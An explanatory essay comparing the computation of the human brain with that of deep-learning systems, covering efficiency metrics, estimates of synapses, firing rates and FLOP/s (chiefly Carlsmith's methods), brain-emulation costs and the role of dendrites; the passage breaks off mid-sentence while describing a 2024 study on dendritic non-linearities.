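# Comparing the computation of brains and deep-learning systems: what is necessary and what is inefficient

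## What does it mean to call a brain or a neural network efficient?

The human brain and the artificial neural networks behind current AI systems both pass signals through enormous numbers of simple connected parts. People have tried to quantify the brain's computation since at least 1958, when an estimate by the mathematician John von Neumann appeared. They have usually compared the result with the computers of their day, and they tend to conclude that either the brain or the computer is "efficient" and the other is not. Efficiency is useful output divided by the resource used to produce it, but there are several resources to choose from, and whether brains or computers rank higher depends on which one is measured.

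The answer matters mostly for forecasts about AI. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil predicted when machine intelligence would arrive partly by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, whose own forecasts also included the cost of training a system. The answer also affects how far AI could go after matching people. The essay *Brain Efficiency* reasons that if the brain is six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) short of the practical physical limits, hardware could improve on it by about that much. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that AI could still gain about 12 orders of magnitude from software and 2 to 6 from chips. Finally, the answer affects how much hardware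 human-level AI would need. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that it would need no more arithmetic than roughly one gaming graphics card can do, though a reader objected that such a card reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's activity is sparse.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. It has a cell body, branches (dendrites) that mostly receive signals, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away and splits into many endings. A synapse is the place where one of these endings meets another neuron across a very thin gap.

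Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, and this difference produces a voltage. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps, which is called a spike. The spike travels down the axon to its endings and lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of neurotransmitter molecules into the gap between the axon and the receiving neuron. The molecules bind to receptors on the receiving neuron and raise or lower its voltage slightly. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and much of learning probably consists of such changes.

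The usual unit for counting the brain's operations is the synaptic event, the arrival of one spike at one synapse. A neuron with 7,000 synapses on its axon therefore produces 7,000 synaptic events each time it fires.

### The brain's basic figures

Most papers give the number of neurons in the human brain as 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure to a 2009 study of four men's brains, whose counts he reconstructed as roughly 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. With only four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he found, of five elderly women, gave 62 to 72 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap between the studies. The gap hardly matters for comparisons with computers, because it is less than a factor of two and the other figures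 used in those comparisons are much less certain.

The number of neurons is also a poor guide to the number of synapses. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only 19% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Most of the rest are small cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with a few synapses each. The research group AI Impacts therefore started from the cortex in *Scale of the Human Brain*. It estimated that the cortex has about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total. The cortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy, so the whole brain might have 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses as the cortex, or 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. The estimate for the rest of the brain is a guess, because AI Impacts knew of no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the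 cortex. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Carlsmith uses a wider range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

The average firing rate is even harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even those are probably overestimates, because electrodes tend to detect the active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

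The alternative is to work backwards from energy. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* sets out a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie:

- The human cortex burns enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules a minute of ATP, the cell's fuel.
- A drug that stops the ion pumps cuts energy use by half, so the pumps take about 1.7 × 10²¹ molecules.
- Holding the cells at their resting voltage accounts for 1.3 × 10²¹ of that, which leaves roughly 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
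- At about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules per spike and 19 billion cortical neurons, the fuel pays for 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

The weakest step is the estimate of how much energy a spike uses, which Lennie scaled up from rat brains. Other researchers also attribute a much larger share of the brain's energy use to signalling. But even if nearly all the energy went on signalling, the estimated firing rate would rise only about eightfold, to a little over one spike per second. Lennie calculated that 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. For the brain as a whole, AI Impacts gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1. Multiplying Carlsmith's rates by the synapse count gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

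The brain's power consumption is the most certain of these figures. Metabolic measurements put it at about 20 watts, which Olin-Ammentorp (2025) uses in *More than MACs*, though *Brain Efficiency* calculates with 10 watts.

### Units, parameters and FLOPs

The artificial counterpart of a neuron is a unit, which is much simpler. It multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. People often compare a parameter to a synaptic weight, and a unit's output to a neuron's firing rate.

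A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer. FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Each use of a connection in a network takes about two FLOPs, one to multiply and one to add. (Some papers count the pair as a single "multiply-accumulate", which halves the total for the same computation.) A language model handles text in tokens, pieces that average about half a word, and an ordinary "dense" model uses each parameter roughly once per token. Processing a token therefore takes about twice as many FLOPs as the model has parameters. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) makes the same simplification, treating FLOPs per token as dependent only on the number of parameters. The rule leaves out the extra work of looking back over a long text. It also needs adjusting for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token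 through only a fraction of the network. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token.

Training adjusts a network's parameters, and inference runs the network afterwards. Training takes far more computation than running the network once. In Carlsmith's example, the image classifier ResNet-152 takes about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. The brain has no such division because it keeps learning while it works, so it is unclear whether to compare its computation with a network's training or its inference.

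### Useful output per unit of what?

The numerator of the ratio, useful output, has to be defined first. It means a stated task done to a stated standard, such as words spoken or exam questions answered correctly. Without the standard, a tiny model that gets a tenth of the answers right on a hundredth of the energy scores ten times better than one that gets them all right. For this reason, Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, declined to combine test scores and energy into one number. They found that energy per correct answer still varied 33-fold among models that scored at least 80% on a competition mathematics exam.

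Efficiency can be measured against operations, energy, memory, data movement, training examples or time, and a good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) showed this in *The Efficiency Misnomer* with variants of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters at every layer, so it looks efficient by parameter count but inefficient by floating-point operations (FLOPs). The reverse is true of the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model that has many parameters but uses few of them for any one input. A model that needs few FLOPs can still be slow, because some steps must wait for earlier ones and fetching numbers from memory often takes longer than multiplying them.

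Speed can mean throughput, the number of examples processed per second, or latency, the time between receiving an example and producing its answer. A machine that processes 100 examples together in one second has a throughput of 100 per second, but its latency is one second.

Memory and data movement matter more for brains and computers than the usual focus on FLOPs suggests. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold between 59 and 590 terabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes in the main memory of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A synapse also stores and uses its weight in the same place, whereas a chip like the H100 has to stream parameters repeatedly from separate memory. Engineers reduce the data movement per request by batching, in which the chip loads the parameters once and applies them to many users' requests at the same time.

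### A speaker and a language model

People converse at about 200 words a minute, or one word every 0.3 seconds. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a brain running on 20 watts uses 6 joules per word. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, the middle of the range above, each word also takes about 3 × 10¹³ synaptic events.

A dense language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per word, at two FLOPs per parameter per token and two tokens per word. Yang and Armour measured the energy use of a model this size on a server with eight H100s, handling one request at a time, and got 33 joules per token, or 66 joules per word.

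So the brain uses one-eleventh as much energy as the model but about 100 times as many operations, if a synaptic event counts as one operation. The brain's figures are uncertain, but even at 10¹³ events per second it would use ten times as many operations as the model. The model is also much faster than the brain. At the power that Yang and Armour recorded, the server produces nearly fifty words a second.

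The energy result is much less robust. Across the seven setups that Yang and Armour tested with and without batching, batching cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.6 on average, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5. The average saving would bring the 70-billion-parameter model down to 10 joules per word, and the largest would bring it below 4, less than the speaker's 6. Olin-Ammentorp, using public measurements of 12 language models that ran in well-chosen batches, found that they typically used less energy per word than a person does. The comparison is imperfect because the speaker's figure counts the whole brain, including the parts busy with seeing and with keeping the body running, while the model's figure covers only the chips and leaves out training. Google's measurements put the full energy of serving its AI at about 1.7 times what the active chips use. Still, the same model on the same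 server can use more or less energy per word than a brain, depending on how many other people are using it.

### Enough, the least possible, and the cost of a copy

Much of the disagreement about the brain's computation comes from running together three quantities.

Sufficient computation is an amount known or argued to be enough for a task, given the right program. Minimum computation is the least any method could use to do a stated task to a stated standard on a stated kind of machine. Simulation cost is the amount of computation a computer uses to reproduce the brain's mechanisms at a chosen level of detail.

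A task can require far fewer operations than a particular system uses to do it. Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, for any *n*. A pupil who adds them one by one needs 99 additions when *n* is 100, so 99 operations are sufficient. But the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three operations, so the minimum is at most three. A computer that reproduced every synaptic event in the pupil's head would need trillions of operations, but that number wouldn't measure how hard the sum is.

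Evidence from the brain can support a claim that some number of FLOP/s is enough for a task, but the minimum may be lower by an unknown margin. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which can show that 100,000 bricks are enough to cross a river but not how few would do. Proving that a task cannot take less requires an argument about all possible methods. The best-known contribution from physics is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release. If the existing bridge were steel, the question of how many bricks it is "equivalent" to would have no clear answer until someone said what the number was for. Carlsmith thinks that talk of the brain's FLOP/s equivalent has the same problem.

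The amount of computation needed to simulate a brain depends almost entirely on the chosen level of detail. Carlsmith reports 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a simplified network model of the brain to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. If a simulation performs a task as well as the brain, the computation it uses is sufficient for that task, but it may be reproducing a great deal of biology that the task doesn't need.

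The amount of computation the brain uses for a task would be close to the minimum required if the brain's methods for that task were close to the best possible and occupied most of the brain. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's study, expected this to be true of at least some tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

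## How do people estimate the brain's computation?

No instrument counts the brain's operations, so every estimate starts from a measurable quantity, such as the number of synapses or the brain's energy supply, and converts it to FLOP/s with an assumption about how much computation it represents. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, groups the estimates into four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's working parts. The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computer's FLOP/s to the whole brain. The communication method uses the number of signals that neurons send each other, and the limit method uses the most computation that the brain's energy supply could support. All four methods estimate how much computation would be sufficient, not the minimum required.

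### Adding up the parts

A brain contains too much chemistry for anyone to model all of it, so the mechanistic method needs a rule for what to leave out. Carlsmith's rule is that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced every cell's signals could therefore skip or summarise the rest. He separately estimates the computation needed for the effect of spikes at synapses, for determining whether each neuron fires, for learning, and for other kinds of signalling.

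For the synapses, the sum is a simple product:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOPs per synaptic event

- With the low value of each input, this gives 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- With the high value of each input, it gives 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Two of the four orders of magnitude between these results come from uncertainty about the synapse count and the firing rate. The other two come from the number of FLOPs per event, which nobody can measure because it depends on how a programmer chooses to model a synapse.

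The case for counting one FLOP per spike at a synapse is that a spike either arrives or doesn't, and one that arrives shifts the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synaptic weight. A program can reproduce that shift with one addition. A connection in an artificial network takes two FLOPs, but the unit's output corresponds to a firing rate, which a neuron needs several spikes to convey. The addition also needn't be very precise. Most estimates put the information in a synapse's strength at a few bits, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

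The high value of 100 FLOPs accounts for some details that a single addition ignores. The effect of a real synapse rises and fades, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allotted at least 40 FLOPs per spike to reproduce that curve over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith raised this to 100 to allow for other complications, such as the randomness in whether a synapse releases neurotransmitter.

To model firing decisions, a simulation needs roughly as many neuron updates as there are spikes arriving at synapses. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, but a spike reaches a given synapse only about once a second or less, while a simulation usually recalculates the state of every neuron at least a thousand times a second. The amount of computation then depends on the model of the neuron. The models Carlsmith considers include a unit like those in artificial networks, the Izhikevich model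 (two equations that imitate many firing patterns) and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the opening and closing of the cell's ion channels. He rounds the number of neurons up to 10¹¹.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit from an artificial network | 1 | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 10,000 | about 10¹⁷ |

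Carlsmith suspects that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, so he uses it for his high-end estimate. However, some research on dendrites suggests that single neurons do much more than any of these models.

The computation used for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Growing new synapses should add little, because it is so rare compared with the 10¹⁴ spikes that arrive at synapses every second. Adjusting the existing weights might take 3 to 5 FLOPs per update under a simple rule that strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active. If the brain uses something like the standard training method for artificial networks, learning would roughly double the computation needed to run the network. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, based on these examples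 and experts' guesses, which again gives a maximum of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He considers this one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

He adds nothing to his estimate for the remaining kinds of signalling, such as slow chemical messengers and signals from glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). He thinks they matter, but most are slower, less precisely targeted or less common than ordinary spikes, so modelling them should take comparatively little computation.

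The total is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The three maximums of 10¹⁷ add up to 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith thinks that sum would be misleadingly precise. The similarity of the ranges for synapses, firing decisions and learning does not make them more credible, because he did not analyse each item independently. He began with one FLOP per synaptic event and saw that a margin of two orders of magnitude would cover various complications.

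### How far off could the sum be?

The total is most sensitive to the assumption that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one step per millisecond and one FLOP per synapse per step, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is at or above the top of Carlsmith's range. By comparison, an average firing rate of 10 spikes per second, which he thinks is probably too high, would raise the high end by only one order of magnitude.

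The method could also greatly overestimate the brain's computation, as Carlsmith shows by applying it to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Nobody can correct the brain estimate by the same factor, because brain parts don't correspond to chip parts. But the example shows that counting parts reveals little when nobody knows what the parts do. The method can also underestimate the brain's computation, if a model at the chosen level of detail couldn't do the brain's tasks.

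### From the retina to the whole brain

The functional method avoids this problem by starting from a task that a computer can do. The best-known example is Moravec's, which uses the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina suits this method because researchers know roughly what it does and can control the light going in while recording the spikes coming out.

Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. The robot-vision programs he knew needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's job would take 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he multiplied by that ratio to get 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

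The multiplication assumes that every piece of brain tissue does as much computing as a piece of retina of the same size. Scaling by the number of cells instead would give less than 10¹² calculations per second, over a hundred times lower than Moravec's answer. The retina has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, before counting its other layers, and the whole brain has fewer than 900 times as many neurons. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who made a similar calculation from the retina in 1989, got a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

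The retina may also be unrepresentative of the brain as a whole, because signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction and it lacks some of the processing that happens in the dendrites of cortical neurons.

Moravec's starting figure may also be too low, because the retina may do more than detect edges and movement. Newer neural networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal output cells need at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, the retina's roughly one million output cells would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure, unless a program could share work between cells. Carlsmith regards these networks as weak evidence for a higher number; they may be much larger than necessary.

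Others have estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from different regions. Kurzweil started from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum that needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, and multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons to get 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. He got 10¹⁴ from models of how the brain locates sounds. The engineer Eric Drexler compared deep-learning systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was enough to match the brain's capacity.

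Carlsmith gives less weight to functional estimates than to mechanistic ones. Even for the visual cortex, which researchers have studied intensively, it isn't clear what the region does, so it isn't clear whether an image classifier does the same job. He treats the estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

### Counting messages and capping the energy

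Moving data may be as large a burden for the brain as it is for computers, since the brain devotes much of its tissue and energy to carrying spikes from place to place. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares the two by communication. TEPS stands for "traversed edges per second". It comes from a supercomputer benchmark in which the machine searches a huge random network by following its connections. A brain can't run the benchmark, but AI Impacts treats each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed connection:

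(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

That is 18 to 640 trillion. The fastest supercomputer on the benchmark in 2014 reached 23 trillion, near the bottom of the range. The comparison depends on the assumption that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the search, and it leaves out all communication within neurons.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* then converted its TEPS estimate into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, and if the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 0.9 × 10¹⁶ and 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the brain's ratio is likely to be similar. There is no obvious reason it should be, because a supercomputer's ratio reflects how its designers divided their budget between processors and wiring.

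AI Impacts presented the communication estimate as a relatively independent check on estimates of computation. That is fair for the TEPS figure, which needs no assumption about FLOPs. The FLOP/s figure is much less independent because, like the mechanistic method, it multiplies the number of synapses by the spike rate. It adds only the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS in supercomputers, which in effect assigns about 500 FLOPs to each synaptic event, where Carlsmith assigns 1 to 100. Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and says he hasn't vetted its estimates.

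The limit method gives an upper bound. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that a brain running on 20 watts could perform at most about 2 × 10²² information-erasing operations per second. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this, although he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

### Why the estimates run from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³

The table below shows some of the estimates Carlsmith collected, including several by Merkle and Kurzweil, who each tried more than one approach. The latest is by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers.

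| Estimate | What it counted | Result per second |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann (1958) | About 14 signals a second for each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells | 10¹¹ bits |
| Moravec (1988) | The retina's job, scaled up to the brain | 10¹⁴ calculations |
| Merkle (1989) | 10¹⁵ synapses, each active 10 times a second | 10¹⁶ synapse operations |
| Merkle (1989) | Synaptic events, worked out from the energy that spikes use | 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations |
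| Kurzweil (1999) | 10¹⁴ connections, each doing 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Upper bound for simulating a personality, with 1,000 calculations per synaptic event | 10¹⁹ calculations |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | A simplified model of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ FLOPs |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | A network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ FLOPs |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | The brain's electrophysiology | 10²² FLOPs |
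| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | The cells' metabolism as well | 10²⁵ FLOPs |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ FLOPs |
| Dettmers (2015) | Possible computation in dendrites and other neural mechanisms | 10²¹ FLOPs |

Most of the 32 orders of magnitude between von Neumann's figure and the highest one come from the choice of what to count. Von Neumann counted signals per nerve cell and left out synapses. Including synapses adds three or four orders of magnitude, and including events inside each cell adds many more. In an informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop on brain emulation, participants favoured a level of detail between spiking neurons and metabolism, but estimates within that range still span seven orders of magnitude. Estimates also differ widely at the molecular level. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that a real-time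 molecular simulation of the brain would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, 13 orders of magnitude below the table's figure for single molecules.

The estimates also use different units. A bit, a "calculation" and a FLOP are different things, and the conversions between them can matter as much as the biology. For example, Robert Freitas and Nick Bostrom both multiplied neurons by synapses by firing rate in the 1990s:

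- Freitas used 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times a second. He counted one bit per signal and divided by 64, because supercomputers handled numbers 64 bits long. The result was about 10¹² FLOP/s.
- Bostrom used 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, firing 100 times a second. He counted five bits per signal and treated every bit as an operation, which comes to about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

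Before rounding, the two estimates differ by a factor of 160,000. Their biological inputs account for a factor of 500, and their treatment of bits accounts for the remaining factor of 320. Carlsmith thinks both firing rates are too high, especially Bostrom's.

Researchers have published at least nine variations of this calculation. Several give results near 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are all wrong if one FLOP per synaptic event is the wrong way to think about the brain.

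### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on its tasks, given the right software, which could be very hard to produce. He puts the probability that this requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

These are his personal degrees of confidence, not the output of a statistical model. On a logarithmic scale, 10¹⁵ is in the middle of his mechanistic range. He also gives it as his median for a narrower quantity, the FLOP/s needed to run one particular type of brain model.

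Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and says that neuroscience has no consensus on the question. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than their colleagues. His conclusion also covers only arithmetic. He assumes the computer has enough memory, and can move data fast enough, to keep its processors busy, which is often untrue of real machines.

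### Simulation costs in 2025

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimated what it would take to simulate brains on current hardware. Unlike Carlsmith, they want a program that reproduces the causes of the brain's activity at some level of biological detail, not just one that does the same tasks.

They list how many operations it takes to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. The simplest model, leaky integrate-and-fire, treats the neuron as a leaky container that fills with input. When the level reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the level resets. The last column below scales their counts to one second of the whole brain by multiplying them by 1,000 milliseconds and 86 billion neurons.

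| Neuron model | What the program keeps track of | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOP/s for all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Voltage | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich, coarse time steps | Voltage and a recovery process | 10 to 40 | 9 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich, fine time steps | The same | Hundreds or thousands | About 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ or more |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Voltage and the state of several ion channels | A few hundred to well over 1,000 | About 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ or more |

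The Izhikevich model, which Carlsmith treats as a reasonable default at 13 FLOPs per millisecond, can need as much computation as the Hodgkin–Huxley model if the simulation has to be accurate. Its savings in computation therefore depend on accepting rougher results. The comparison doesn't show whether the brain's tasks need that accuracy.

These totals leave out the synapses, which often account for most of the computation. Zanichelli and colleagues consider two models of a whole brain. The simpler one combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses whose effect rises and fades. The other divides each neuron into five connected sections, each with its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and uses synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither model could form lasting memories, because neither includes long-term changes in synaptic weights. Both also omit glia and the chemical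 messengers that act on whole groups of neurons.

Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain depend heavily on how the simulation updates synapses. A conventional "time-based" simulation updates every synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that makes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ updates per second, and each update may take several FLOPs. An "event-driven" simulation of the same biology updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second in the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that switching to event-driven synapses cut the total computation by several orders of magnitude, even when the neurons were still updated at every time step.

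They concluded that a time-based simulation of a human brain would need a large cluster of chips, but that the largest clusters could run it. Their example was Colossus, the cluster built by the AI company xAI, whose 100,000 H100 chips could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Another team had already used 14,000 chips for a simplified model at human scale. The main obstacle is now moving data rather than arithmetic. Every two years over two decades, the peak speed of processors grew by a factor of 3, the speed of memory by 1.6 and the speed of connections between chips by 1.4, so processors in a large brain simulation may spend much of their time waiting for data.

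Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for a faithful brain emulation "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail it needs. They quote Sandberg and Bostrom's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which excludes simulating single molecules. The range had not narrowed in seventeen years, despite faster chips and better brain maps.

### How independent is the support for 10¹⁵?

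The estimates rely heavily on one another, so finding 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in several places is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Carlsmith took his firing rate mainly from AI Impacts' work, which relies on Lennie's energy calculation. His operation counts for neuron models come from a 2004 paper by Eugene Izhikevich, and he notes that he didn't verify them. Zanichelli and colleagues used the same paper, along with operation counts from a 2014 study by Skocik and Long. They also cited Carlsmith to support the idea that five sections per neuron would probably capture what dendrites do.

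Forecasts also reuse these numbers. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, drew on his analysis to estimate when it would become feasible to train various AI systems. A paper that takes 10¹⁵ from Carlsmith, or from a forecast built on his work, adds no new evidence about the brain, because it relies on the same firing rate and the same guess about how much computation a synaptic event requires.

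Moravec's and Drexler's estimates are more independent, because they start from what computers can do and don't depend on how much computation a synaptic event is assumed to take. Moravec's estimate is 10¹⁴ and Drexler's is at or below 10¹⁵. They support Carlsmith's figure only modestly, because each depends on a judgement about how much of the brain's work a program had matched. A different standard of comparison would have changed Moravec's estimate by a factor of a hundred.

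A better test would be to simulate a small nervous system successfully, then simplify the model until it no longer behaves like the animal. The obvious candidate is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and a wiring diagram known since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models could reproduce specific behaviours. They recommend collecting complete data on worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish to find out which biological details matter before anyone pays to simulate a mammal.

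## Which details of a neuron have to be counted?

Nobody has simulated an animal's nervous system well enough to find out which details it can do without, so researchers have to judge each biological process on indirect evidence. They need to know whether behaviour depends on the process and how much computation it would take to reproduce. Chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons, for example, have large effects on behaviour but may take little computation to model. Other processes take a great deal of computation to simulate in detail, but a much simpler program might perform the same function.

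Two small circuits illustrate the second possibility. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce the rhythms that move the stomach muscles. Carlsmith reports that when researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, very different synapse strengths and cell properties gave very similar rhythms. A program therefore needn't copy one particular set of values. In locusts, a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions seems to use the physics of its dendrites and cell body to compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a computer could do directly.

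Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological mechanisms help it move smoothly between modes of operation, and that most computer models can't reproduce those transitions. So a model that matches the circuit's steady rhythm may still lack something the animal needs.

### Dendrites

Dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body, which is all they do in the simplest neuron models. Inputs that arrive close together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, and dendrites can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five times as many spikes as cell bodies during sleep and ten times as many during exploration. Carlsmith infers that dendritic spikes are probably important for something, because energy is scarce in the brain. Their importance for behaviour is less clear,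 because many of the experiments used tissue in a dish and some of the effects occur only with particular patterns of input.

Even if dendrites matter, they may add little arithmetic. Dario Amodei, an adviser on Carlsmith's study, pointed out that a dendrite is a branching tree, so each synapse affects mainly its own branch. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses, an addition takes 1 FLOP, and a "non-linear" step, whose output is not proportional to its input, takes 10.

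- Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,000 additions and one non-linear step, or 1,010 FLOPs.
- With ten branches of 100 synapses each, every branch needs 110 FLOPs. The cell body needs 10 additions and a non-linear step of its own, so the total is 1,120 FLOPs.

The branches add only 11%. A dendritic tree can't have more non-linear steps than inputs, so on these assumptions dendrites could add at most a factor of about 11.

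The argument works only if the program recalculates every synapse at every time step. Carlsmith counts only the spikes that arrive when he estimates the computation for synapses. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, about one spike arrives per millisecond, and processing it takes one addition. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond would multiply the computation by a hundred or more. Carlsmith thinks the program may be able to update the branches less often, but he considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

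Simple models of dendrites have predicted the behavior of more detailed ones fairly well. In a 2003 study of a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron (the main excitatory cell of the cortex), a one-layer network explained 82% of the variation in the cell's response, and a two-layer network explained 94%. This supports including dendrites, but only as one extra layer of simple units.

Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons*, studied what a neuron gains from that extra layer. In their model, as in experiments on cortical cells, a branch's output rises gradually with weak input, jumps once the input passes a threshold and then levels off. They compared this neuron with one that has the same number of synapses but just adds up its inputs, measuring how many random input patterns each could learn to answer correctly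 by firing or staying silent.

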